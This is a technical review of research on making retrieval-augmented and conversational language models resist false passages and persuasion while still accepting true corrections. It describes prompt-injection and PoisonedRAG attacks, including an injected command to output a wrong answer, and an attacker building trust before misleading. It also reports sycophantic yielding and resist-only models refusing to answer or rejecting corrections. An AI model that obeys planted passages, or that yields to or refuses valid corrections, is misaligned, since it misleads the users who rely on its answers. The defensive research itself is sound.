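*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces RAAT, a training method that gives Llama 2 7B four versions of each question. One has only a golden passage, and the others add a distractor on the same topic, an unrelated passage or a counterfactual passage. The target is always the true answer. The filtered training data cover about 94,000 questions.

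At each step, RAAT calculates the prediction loss for all four versions but uses only the largest and smallest:

loss = L_max + w × (L_max − L_min)²

The first term focuses training on the version the model currently handles worst. The second, whose weight *w* the developer chooses, penalizes large differences between versions. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) describes this second term as a way to stop the model from overreacting to the hardest passages. RAAT also trains the model to classify the type of noise and adds the error on that task to the loss.

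Suppose the losses are 0.3 with the golden passage alone, 0.4 with an unrelated passage, 0.6 with a distractor and 1.2 with a false passage, and *w* is 0.1. The total is 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.9² = 1.281. The best way to reduce it is to improve the answer with the false passage. But the total would also fall, to 1.264, if the loss with the golden passage alone rose from 0.3 to 0.4 and nothing else changed. The second term therefore slightly rewards the model for doing worse on its easiest version, which will often be the one without noise. This could lower clean accuracy, although the first term matters much more in this example.

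Fang and colleagues report significant improvements under the different kinds of noise. But every training example with a false passage also included a golden passage. RAAT thus teaches a model to pick the right passage out of a mixed set, which is a different problem from handling only a false passage, or several false ones that agree.

### Learning to recognize edited passages

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect false passages explicitly. They used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which encodes each passage separately and then generates an answer from all the encodings together. They added a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts from each encoding whether the passage was altered. They made the altered training passages by swapping names, as Longpre and colleagues had done.

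The loss has three parts:

loss = answer loss + classification loss + contrastive loss

The answer loss rewards the true answer. The classification loss penalizes mistakes about which passages are altered. The contrastive loss compares altered and original passages for the same question, so that the more common original passages don't dominate the training. Since the discriminator and the answering system share an encoder, the answering system can use what the encoder has learned about alterations. Hong and colleagues also inserted the discriminator's predictions into prompts for GPT-3.5.

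The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on NQ, with five passages per question:

| Altered passages | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

The discriminator improved accuracy by about 4 to 6 points when some passages were false and did not reduce clean accuracy. But when 35% of the passages were false, FiD with the discriminator still scored nearly 27 points below its clean accuracy. At that level, GPT-3.5 scored lower with the passages than without any, when it scored 36.8.

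With 25% of the passages altered, the discriminator caught 65% of the altered ones, and 96% of the passages it flagged were altered. So it wrongly flagged only about 1% of the original passages. When GPT-3.5 had to find the altered passages itself, it caught 51% of them, and only 32% of the passages it flagged were altered.

After this training, FiD still took most of its correct answers from the passages. It answered 63.2% of the questions correctly with unaltered passages and the discriminator, but only 14.7% without passages. This is the best evidence from any of these methods that a model can learn to resist false passages and still learn from true ones. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers did not separately test questions the model answered incorrectly from memory.

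The discriminator may also have learned to detect editing rather than falsehood, because the edits left inconsistencies that a journalist's honest mistake would not. In one altered passage, the founder of Victoria's Secret is renamed Patrick Denham, but his wife is still called Gaye Raymond. Hong and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 27.5% of the altered passages they examined.

Hong and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 rewrite passages for training and the stronger GPT-4 rewrite others for testing. FiD then gained an average of 5.6 points on TriviaQA but only 1.3 on NQ, which could be chance, since these tests used 256 questions. The discriminator still detected 63% to 69% of the altered NQ passages, so detecting a false passage did not reliably prevent a wrong answer. They also found that a discriminator had to train on both kinds of alteration to handle both.

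The discriminator could also have learned to recognize machine writing, because a language model had rewritten the false passages in this training set and left the true ones alone. If so, it might flag a true correction that someone drafted with a chatbot. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that models may pick up on artificial features of such data.

### Training on true and false conflicts

Training on both true corrections and falsehoods seems the obvious way to teach a model to tell them apart. Tran and colleagues list three methods from 2025 that move in this direction. RbFT trains a model to detect defective passages and to extract what is useful from a set that includes irrelevant and counterfactual ones. The other two train a model to prefer some responses over others. One takes the relevance of the passages into account, and the other favours reasoning that resolves conflicts correctly.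 For the Warsaw Pact question, this last method could train a model to prefer "Hungary" to "Poland" after a true correction, and "Hungary" to "Russia" after a false passage. Training on persuasion in both directions applies the same idea to conversations.

Mixing the examples is not enough, though. Suppose that the passage is right in a share *m* of the conflicts in the training set, and that nothing in the input shows which ones. If the model gives the passage's answer with probability *p* and the competing answer with probability 1 − *p*, its average loss is:

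loss = −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when *p* equals *m*. With equal numbers of true and false conflicts, the model learns to follow half of the passages, whatever their quality. When 80% of the conflicts are true, it learns to follow 80% of the passages in both true and false conflicts.

Reinforcement learning makes this more extreme. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*). The model then does best by always following the passage if *m* is above one half, and never following it if *m* is below. Rewarding right answers is another form of the true-answer target, so agents such as SOAR and Search-R1 have the same problem. In either case, the model can only learn to tell true passages from false ones if the input contains some evidence of which are true, such as an informative source label, a date or a second independent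 passage. Without such evidence, the developer's choice of training mixture only determines how often the model follows the passage.

Using a correction is also harder than repeating it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models a premise and asked a yes-or-no question that required combining it with knowledge from their training. For example, if excessive rain caused deserts to expand, would it promote the growth of cacti? They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 160 such examples with explanations.

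When the premise added something new, models without fine-tuning were right 60% to 75% of the time, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o about 90%. When the premise contradicted what the models knew, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing, and fine-tuning improved it only marginally. KAFT's test was easier because the model only had to copy the answer from the passage. Yamin and colleagues also report that this kind of fine-tuning often damages a model's existing knowledge. Li and colleagues found little sign that their models had memorized the false answers, but that check did not show whether the models had forgotten true ones.

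## Training to resist and to accept persuasion

In a conversation, the other party may argue for a false claim or a true correction, and may repeat it if the model disagrees. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both cases. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, rewards the right answer whether the model has to keep it or adopt it, much like the methods that pair false passages with true answers.

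### Conversations that branch

The training data come from two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussing trivia questions. Each model first answers alone, because a model that sees the other's answer usually adopts it. They then take turns replying. A model trying to persuade writes three replies, one using logic, one appealing to emotion and one claiming expertise. A model being persuaded writes two, one after being told that the other agent is always right and one after being told never to change its answer. Each reply starts a new branch, which ends when the models agree or after four turns.

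Every reply receives a score:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0, + the scores of the replies directly below it

Suppose a model has correctly answered that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, and another model argues for 1998. A reply that keeps 1931 is correct and tends to lead to more correct answers, so it scores higher than a reply that accepts 1998. The two replies form a preference pair that rewards resistance. If the first model had answered 1998 and the other had argued for 1931, the pair should reward acceptance.

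The scoring does not guarantee this, because it adds up points without dividing by the number of replies. Accepting 1931 at once ends the branch with a score of 1. Refusing scores 0, but the other model may then repeat the right answer in all three styles, which brings the branch's total to 3. Such a pair would teach the model to reject correct answers, although the results below suggest that these pairs did not dominate the training.

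### The preference loss

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(preferred)/*p*₀(preferred)) − log(*p*(rejected)/*p*₀(rejected))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and *p*₀ is the frozen copy's probability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start both models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.49. The model learns about truth and the speaker only through the choice of pairs, because the formula has no term for either.

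Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models on the same amount of data. They trained a resist-only model on pairs that reward keeping a right answer, an accept-only model on pairs that reward adopting one, and a balanced model on equal numbers of both.

### The three models compared

The table shows results from three tests, as percentages averaged over three training runs. The misinformation rate is the share of cases in which a model adopted a false answer after an adversary argued for it over several rounds. The next two columns give accuracy on 1,000 trivia questions before and after the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The last two columns come from conversations with mixed persuasion, where the other speaker argues against a right answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the rest.

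| Model | Misinformation rate | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 44.0 | 53.5 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Accept-only | 68.5 | 53.7 | 34.7 | 20.9 | 62.6 |
| Resist-only | 17.1 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Balanced | 41.8 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 54.4 | 61.6 | 34.4 | 27.1 | 59.2 |
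| Accept-only | 57.5 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 27.6 | 57.4 |
| Resist-only | 29.9 | 32.0 | 29.1 | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Balanced | 38.4 | 54.7 | 52.4 | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 60.8 | 73.1 | 40.1 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept-only | 85.8 | 65.2 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist-only | 15.1 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Resist-only training had the lowest misinformation rate for every model, but it reduced the rate of accepted corrections by 40 to 48 percentage points. The untrained 70B model accepted about 62% of corrections, and the resist-only version accepted 14%. In one conversation, a resist-only model rejected the claim that Martin Peters had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final and attributed the goal to a German player.

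The resist-only models also lost accuracy before anyone challenged them. In some training runs they refused to answer questions at all, which may account for part of their low misinformation rate. Their accuracy barely fell after the challenge because they had given fewer right answers to begin with.

A model that always kept its answer, or always switched, would average 50% across the last two columns. The three resist-only models did worse, averaging between 32% and 44%. The balanced models average 56%, 61% and 75%, compared with 45%, 43% and 58% for the untrained ones. The balanced models therefore became better at telling corrections from falsehoods, not just more reluctant to change their answers.

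Accept-only training did little even for its own goal of making models accept corrections. Acceptance rose for the 70B model but fell slightly for the two smaller ones, which already accepted most of what they were told. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar experiment with arithmetic problems in which the user was always right. After training, the model also confirmed users' wrong answers.

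With balanced training, Mistral's misinformation rate hardly changed on average, but it rose from 31% to 55% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The 70B model's accuracy was almost the same before and after the challenge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say this shows that balanced training eliminated flipping, but accuracy would also stay the same if equal numbers of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

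### Who speaks first in a team

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then had a 70B and an 8B Llama model discuss trivia questions. When neither model was trained, the team's accuracy depended heavily on which spoke first. The 70B model raised the team's accuracy to about its own level if the 8B model went first, but accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model did.

Speaking order matters because both models answer alone before the discussion, so the model that speaks first is also the first to respond to the other's answer. The stronger model did worse when it spoke first because it gave up correct answers. The difference in accuracy between the two orders was 82% of the original difference between the models. Accept-only training of the 70B model reduced this to 51%, and balanced training reduced it to 18%. Balanced training also raised average team accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. The resist-only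 model disagreed with everything and lowered its partner's accuracy.

The benefit also appeared on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of commonsense reasoning. Untrained teams scored 78.5% when the 8B model went first and 73.2% when the 70B model did. With the balanced 70B model, the scores were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. Training removed the penalty for letting the 70B model go first but did not improve on the untrained team's best score. This is still useful because a developer may not know which of two models is stronger on a given question.

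### What the balanced model compares

The balanced 8B model changed its answer when it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these decisions with six predictors, including the probability the model gave to each answer, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the proposed answer was right. The regression predicted 96.4% of the decisions, and the two answer probabilities alone predicted 95.9%. None of the other predictors was significant.

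Plausibility is informative because a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. It therefore provides the evidence needed for training on mixed conflicts. But the model judges plausibility from its parametric knowledge, so the method should work best on subjects the model knows well, and a plausible falsehood on an unfamiliar subject would still persuade it.

This comparison does not take the speaker's reliability into account. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model uses its prior but treats all speakers the same. Training gave it no basis for distinguishing between them, because the speakers had no names or past records, and claims of expertise accompanied both right and wrong answers.

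### Later tests of balanced training

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions. Another model supplied arguments over three turns, for the right answer if Llama had been wrong and for a wrong one if it had been right. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects, and SALAD-Bench, which covers safety. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

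| Training | MMLU-Pro, corrections accepted | MMLU-Pro, falsehoods adopted | SALAD-Bench, corrections accepted | SALAD-Bench, falsehoods adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 94.2 |
| Resist-only | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Balanced | 89.4 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 14.0 |

After resist-only training, the model again accepted almost no corrections. Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, where the gap between the two rates reached 56 points, but the gap was only 16 points on MMLU-Pro. This difference would be expected if the balanced model relied on plausibility, because without persuasion it answered 89% of the safety questions correctly but only 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The model could also have learned to prefer safe answers whatever the argument, since the right answer on SALAD-Bench is always the safe one. GPT-4o, a larger model without this training,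 had a 34-point gap on MMLU-Pro, more than twice that of the balanced 8B model.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that training models both to resist pressure and to accept correction often fails. They also used DPO, on two Llama models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Some training examples rewarded keeping a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason, and others rewarded correcting a mistake after reading a reference note. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes of answer by 33 points, but it also reduced justified ones by 54. Training on both kinds of example failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

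These failures are surprising because the task looks easier than the one Stengel-Eskin and colleagues set. The pressure contained no evidence and the notes were always true, so a model could have succeeded by accepting notes and ignoring bare assertions. Resist-only training did not always do harm. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, it made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to yield to pressure and more likely to use the notes. Qwen3 yielded to pressure only 17% of the time before training, but training it to resist made it yield more often on all four datasets.

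Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding and updating rely on many of the same internal mechanisms. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating, depending on the model. If so, adjusting activations to suppress one behaviour would tend to suppress the other.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) attributes part of the conflict to short replies. He asked Qwen3 4B multiple-choice questions, challenged every answer with "Are you sure?", and limited the length of the reply before the final answer. With at most 96 tokens, the model abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and the challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With at most 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and the challenge raised accuracy by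 5.7 points.

Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The challenge raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3 4B with long replies, initial accuracy was 66%, below the limit of 76%. A model with the same two rates that was initially right 90% of the time would lose about 8 percentage points. The same tendency can therefore look useful or harmful depending on the set of questions used to test it.

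Lee changed Qwen3 4B's activations to make it abandon fewer right answers. The strongest setting stopped it from abandoning any, but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. However, he tested this without letting the model reason. Signals in the model that predicted corrections also predicted abandoned answers when replies were short, but not when they were long. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues capped most replies at 80 tokens, so longer replies might have narrowed the differences between their models.

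Longer reasoning probably helps by giving the model room to check a claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models adopt a user's claim more often when checking it takes a lot of work, and that both models tested stopped conceding on hard puzzles when reasoning was set to the maximum.

### Judging the speaker

None of this training teaches a model which speakers to trust, but it can change how the model treats a type of speaker. Ma and colleagues presented the same true notes either as reference notes or as the user's own claims. Before training, all four models corrected fewer mistakes when the notes came from the user. Qwen3 corrected an average of 53.7% of its mistakes with reference notes and 40.0% with user claims. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to resist pressure on mathematical problems, its use of reference notes fell by 18 points, while its use of the same notes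 from a user fell by 53 points. The model seems to have learned partly to distrust users regardless of what they say.

Models without special training respond to a speaker's history, though not always sensibly. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied how often other agents had agreed with the model in earlier rounds. Qwen2.5 14B kept 73.6% of its right answers against implausible objections when the other agents had never agreed with it, but only 51.2% when they had always agreed. When the others gave the right answer, the same change in history raised the share of mistakes it corrected only from 67.1% to 72.5%. Past agreement is a poor measure of reliability, because an agent may agree with the model by sharing its errors. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity also depends on the other agents' group identity.

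In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding right answers teaches a model to use a speaker's record of accuracy. Their models saw five earlier rounds in which one agent had always been right and another always wrong, then received both agents' answers to a new question. After training with GRPO, Qwen2.5 3B solved 86.5% of maths problems when it could read the agents' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the agents, so that the one with the good record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have failed, but accuracy fell only to 81.1% because the model had learned to judge the current arguments. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%, below the 64.9% of a model trained to answer alone.

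Their remedy splits the task into two stages. The model first sees only the earlier rounds and earns a reward for naming the more reliable agent. It then answers the new question using its own summary of those rounds. When the agents gave answers without reasoning, this raised accuracy on the maths problems from 73.0% to 81.1%. Accuracy was 75.7% with the same two stages but a reward only for the final answer. Adding the reward for naming the reliable agent to a single stage lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because the model could earn that reward by looking at the current answers.

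The record listed the agents' earlier answers without marking which were right, so the model had to judge them from its own knowledge. The model can then assess a speaker's reliability on questions it understands and use that assessment on a question it doesn't. But a good record can also mislead the model. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the agents, the performance of Gemini 3 Flash with the two-stage method fell by more than 40%. An attacker could exploit this by answering honestly until the model trusts them.

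## Prompting a model to assess its sources first

A developer who cannot retrain a model can prompt it to assess its sources before it answers. The prompt has to define a good source, and the usual definitions favour claims that most of the passages or the model's own memory support. This helps the model reject a false claim that appears in an isolated passage, but it can also make the model reject a true one.

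### Chain-of-defensive-thought

Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, modified an ordinary RAG prompt that had four solved examples, each with a passage, a question and a short answer. They numbered the passages and told the model to pick out the relevant ones, choose the most reliable of those, and answer only from the passages it chose. They also added to each example a line of reasoning that names the chosen passages by number.

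They also added a fifth example, the only one in which passages disagree. Passage 1 gives a code sequence as 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13, 15. Passages 3 and 4 give it as 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, and passage 2 mentions only that experts created it. The question is which number follows 9. The example identifies passages 1, 3 and 4 as relevant and passages 3 and 4 as the most reliable, so it gives the answer as 10. The instruction defines the most reliable passage as "the context supported by the majority of others", so a model can follow it without considering publisher, date or style.

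The researchers tested 18 models, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 news questions from RealTime QA. Each question came with ten passages from Google Search, and the researchers corrupted the last passage in one of two ways. In a prompt injection, the passage contains a command, such as to output "10-year period" when asked how long the Great Pyramid took to build. In knowledge corruption, the passage contains invented text that supports a wrong answer, as in PoisonedRAG.

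In the best-known result, a prompt injection cut GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 60% to 3%, but with chain-of-defensive-thought it stayed at 50%. Invented texts did less damage. Averaged over all models and both datasets, the method raised accuracy by 25 percentage points against injections and by 12 against invented texts. The table shows results for invented texts on RealTime QA, where they did more harm than on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the percentage with the ordinary prompt, then with chain-of-defensive-thought.

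| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one invented text | Responses containing the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 → 69 | 39 → 55 | 47 → 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 → 67 | 63 → 63 | 41 → 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68 → 76 | 64 → 70 | 31 → 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 → 68 | 39 → 60 | 51 → 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68 → 71 | 25 → 62 | 65 → 22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 67 → 70 | 9 → 14 | 86 → 85 |

Each figure is based on 100 questions and has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the averages are more reliable than any single row. Clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points on average, effectively no change.

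The last column counts every response that contains the false answer, so it may overstate how often a model adopted that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two figures with the new prompt, 70% and 48%, add up to 118%, so at least 18 of its 100 responses contained both the right answer and the false one. Some of these may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The new prompt adds an example, shows irrelevant passages next to relevant ones, defines reliability, and makes the model write before it answers. Wang and colleagues did not test these changes separately or against a simple warning, so the gain could come mostly from the majority rule or from including one solved conflict.

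### How many votes a falsehood needs

A majority rule suited these tests because nine of the ten passages were untouched. In practice the majority can be much smaller. One question was how many books companies were using to train AI systems. Only four of the genuine passages gave a figure near 200,000, while the invented one gave 1.5 million. GPT-4o chose the four because their numbers were close together. With five invented passages, a majority rule would have picked the false figure, and the attack on search agents that Yang, Zeng and Li studied used up to eight copies.

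The rule treats a lone correction like a lone falsehood. If nine pages repeat last year's figure and one gives the new one, a model that follows the instruction will report last year's. The prompt also tells the model not to use prior knowledge, so the model should accept a true passage that contradicts its memory as long as other passages agree with it. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the model accepted corrections in either situation.

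### Astute RAG: memory as one more source

Astute RAG lets the model's memory take part in the comparison. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The model sees only the question and writes a passage from memory, or "I don't know" if it is unsure.
2. It receives this passage together with the retrieved ones, each marked as coming from its own memory or from external retrieval. It groups passages that agree, keeps conflicting ones apart and leaves out irrelevant ones.
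3. It proposes an answer for each group, gives each answer a confidence score based on credibility and agreement, and selects the best-supported one.

The default version calls the model twice per question because one prompt handles both the second and third steps. Developers can repeat the grouping, but each repetition helps less than the one before.

In one published example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. Its answer from memory was Zachary Levi, which was wrong, though one retrieved passage seemed to support it. Four other passages named Jason Lee. The model's response mentioned this conflict between its memory and the external sources, gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and so changed the answer to Lee. In a second example, the model's memory and one retrieved passage agreed that Jack Nicholson had won an Oscar, and it reported a confidence of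 100%. The answer was right, but agreement between two sources does not justify certainty, particularly if the model learned the fact from the page it then retrieved.

The main test used 1,042 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the answer, but nobody had deliberately added false ones. Switching from ordinary RAG to Astute RAG raised accuracy from 55.5% to 61.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 53.7% to 59.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 48.3% to 51.3% for the much smaller Mistral-Nemo.

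Results for Gemini with parts of the method removed indicate where its gain came from:

| What Gemini 1.5 Pro used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No passages | 51.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 53.7% |
| Retrieved passages, after filtering out irrelevant ones | 54.8% |
| Retrieved passages and a passage from memory | 54.7% |
| Both, after filtering out irrelevant ones | 57.9% |
| Astute RAG without the source marks | 58.6% |
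| Astute RAG | 59.2% |

Adding a passage from the model's memory and filtering the search results each gained only about a point, but doing both gained four. Grouping the passages added a little more. Telling the model which passages came from its memory added 0.6 points, or about six questions, which could be chance. These labels distinguish memory from retrieval but not one website from another, so the experiment doesn't show whether information about publishers would have helped.

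Wang and colleagues also looked at the 19.2% of questions on which Claude was right either with passages or without them, but not both. Its unaided answer was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and its answer based on the passages in 52.6%, so a model that always followed one side would score about 50%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of them, which shows that it did more than simply favor memory or the passages more often.

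The 80% is not broken down by which side was right, but it limits the possibilities. If *c* is the share of corrections accepted and *k* the share of right answers from memory that the model gives up, then:

0.526*c* + 0.474(1 − *k*) = 0.80

The model accepted between 62% and 100% of the corrections, and the study does not narrow that range further. The rate is 62% if the model gave up none of its right answers and 100% if it gave up 42% of them.

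### InstructRAG: explaining which documents are useful

*InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) has the model write a rationale explaining how the retrieved documents lead to the answer. The developer gives a model some training questions with retrieved documents and the right answers. The model identifies the useful documents and explains how they support the answer, or explains the answer from its own knowledge if none of them does. The developer then puts two of these questions and their rationales into the prompt as examples. For a new question, the model writes the same kind of rationale without being told the answer. Each new question needs only one model call, because the examples are prepared in advance. The same rationales can be used for fine-tuning.

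Wei and colleagues compared the InstructRAG prompt with one whose examples had plain answers. On five question sets, InstructRAG raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The largest gain was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the 8B model's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 50.4%. On TriviaQA, retrieved documents without examples lowered the 70B model's accuracy from 80.6% to 76.3%, and InstructRAG raised it to 81.2%.

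Part of InstructRAG's gain, like CAG's, comes from a scoring rule that favours long responses. On Natural Questions, InstructRAG beat a prompt without examples by 5.3 points under this rule, but by only 3.1 when GPT-4o judged the answers.

The content of the rationales mattered more than naming documents. When Wei and colleagues replaced the rationales with a fixed sentence listing the documents that contained the answer's words, accuracy on PopQA fell from 64.2% to 60.0%, below the 63.1% for plain answers. Matching words often selected the wrong documents, which may explain the drop. Chain-of-defensive-thought uses similarly bare sentences without losing clean accuracy, but its handwritten examples list the correct documents.

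InstructRAG has the model judge whether a document is useful rather than whether it is true. The study used ordinary search results, in which most bad documents are merely off topic. It did not measure whether the model adopted planted falsehoods or accepted corrections.

### Both prompts against a planted passage

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a new filter, but it also compares Astute RAG and InstructRAG under the same attacks on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers planted one PoisonedRAG passage among ten and used 100 questions from each of three datasets. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and dataset, except for the times, which are averaged only over the datasets.

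| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one false passage | False-adoption rate | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 75.9% | 50.0% | 43.2% | 0.5 |
| InstructRAG | 77.9% | 56.6% | 37.9% | 0.9 |
| Astute RAG | 74.8% | 69.1% | 16.1% | 2.5 |

InstructRAG had the best clean accuracy but gave little protection against false passages. A false passage that directly answers the question looks like the most useful one, so asking the model for useful documents can lead it to choose that passage. Astute RAG cut false adoption by more than half but lost about a point of clean accuracy.

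Astute RAG also took about five times as long as ordinary RAG. Wang and colleagues had reported that it used less than 5% more tokens, but most tokens in a RAG system are in the retrieved passages, which a model processes quickly. Generating text is slower, and Astute RAG makes the model generate a passage, a set of summaries and several candidate answers.

Quan and colleagues object that such methods fail when the model has no information about the subject, or when the false passage agrees with something the model has already learned. Their questions came from popular datasets, and even small models have a good deal of information about those subjects. They did not test true passages that contradict what a model has learned, so the low false-adoption rate may partly reflect a general tendency to keep the original answer.

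### Warnings and specific instructions

A much simpler prompt warns the model that some documents may be false. The warning doesn't identify which ones, so a model can obey it by trusting all of them less. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) adds a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and measures the percentage change in how often models accept misinformation. That measure would improve just as much if the model became equally suspicious of true statements.

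More specific messages can change what a model does without changing what it reports believing. *Beyond Belief* (2026) borrows prebunking from research on human readers, which means explaining how a deception works before the reader meets it. In one experiment, two models read false claims that called for an action, such as using a tool in a way that caused a loss. Prebunking cut the odds of acting on the false claim by a factor of 3.97 (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 11.24). A model that would otherwise act half the time would then act 20% of the time, with a range of 8% to 42% across the interval. Yet Gemma 2 27B's rating of how credible the false claims were did not fall (3.95 before and 4.05 after), so a developer who checked only its reported beliefs would have missed the benefit.

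Lengthening a prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of what is added, so the experiment also included, as a control, an unrelated message of the same length and style as one of the prebunking messages. Neither chain-of-defensive-thought nor InstructRAG was tested against such a control.

The repetition experiment by Schuster and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing general and specific instructions, and the specific instruction worked only slightly better. Specific instructions can also backfire, as happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected for copied reports.

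A test of such prompts therefore needs both true and false passages that contradict the model's answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, proposes pairing the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update and evidence too weak to decide. Researchers could then vary the date and origin of the evidence while keeping the possible answers the same, and report how often the model changed its answer when it should have and when it shouldn't have. None of the studies of the three structured prompts above reports both figures.

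### What a model can judge from the text

Without outside information about a source, a model can judge it by only a few cues. One is style. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues gave models controversial yes-or-no questions and real web pages that argued for different answers, then examined which features of a page made a model adopt its answer. They found that models respond more to relevance than to style. This is a problem for prompts that first have the model select relevant passages, because an attacker writes a false passage to be relevant.

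In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a wrong answer swayed models far more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources than when it presented the answer as the user's belief. A user's claim that a tool had returned the answer swayed most models nearly as much. An attacker can write such a claim as easily as a reference list, so prompting models to pay more attention to signs of authority would also help the attacker.

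A model can also look for contradictions within a passage, which catches careless edits like those in the passages Hong and colleagues altered. But a fluent falsehood written by a language model may contain no contradictions, and a correction may look inconsistent if it quotes the error.

The remaining cue is whether a source agrees with the model's parametric knowledge. This works well on familiar subjects, but any source that corrects the model will contradict that knowledge. If the model rates the source as less credible for contradicting it, its parametric knowledge counts twice, once in rating the source and again in choosing the answer.

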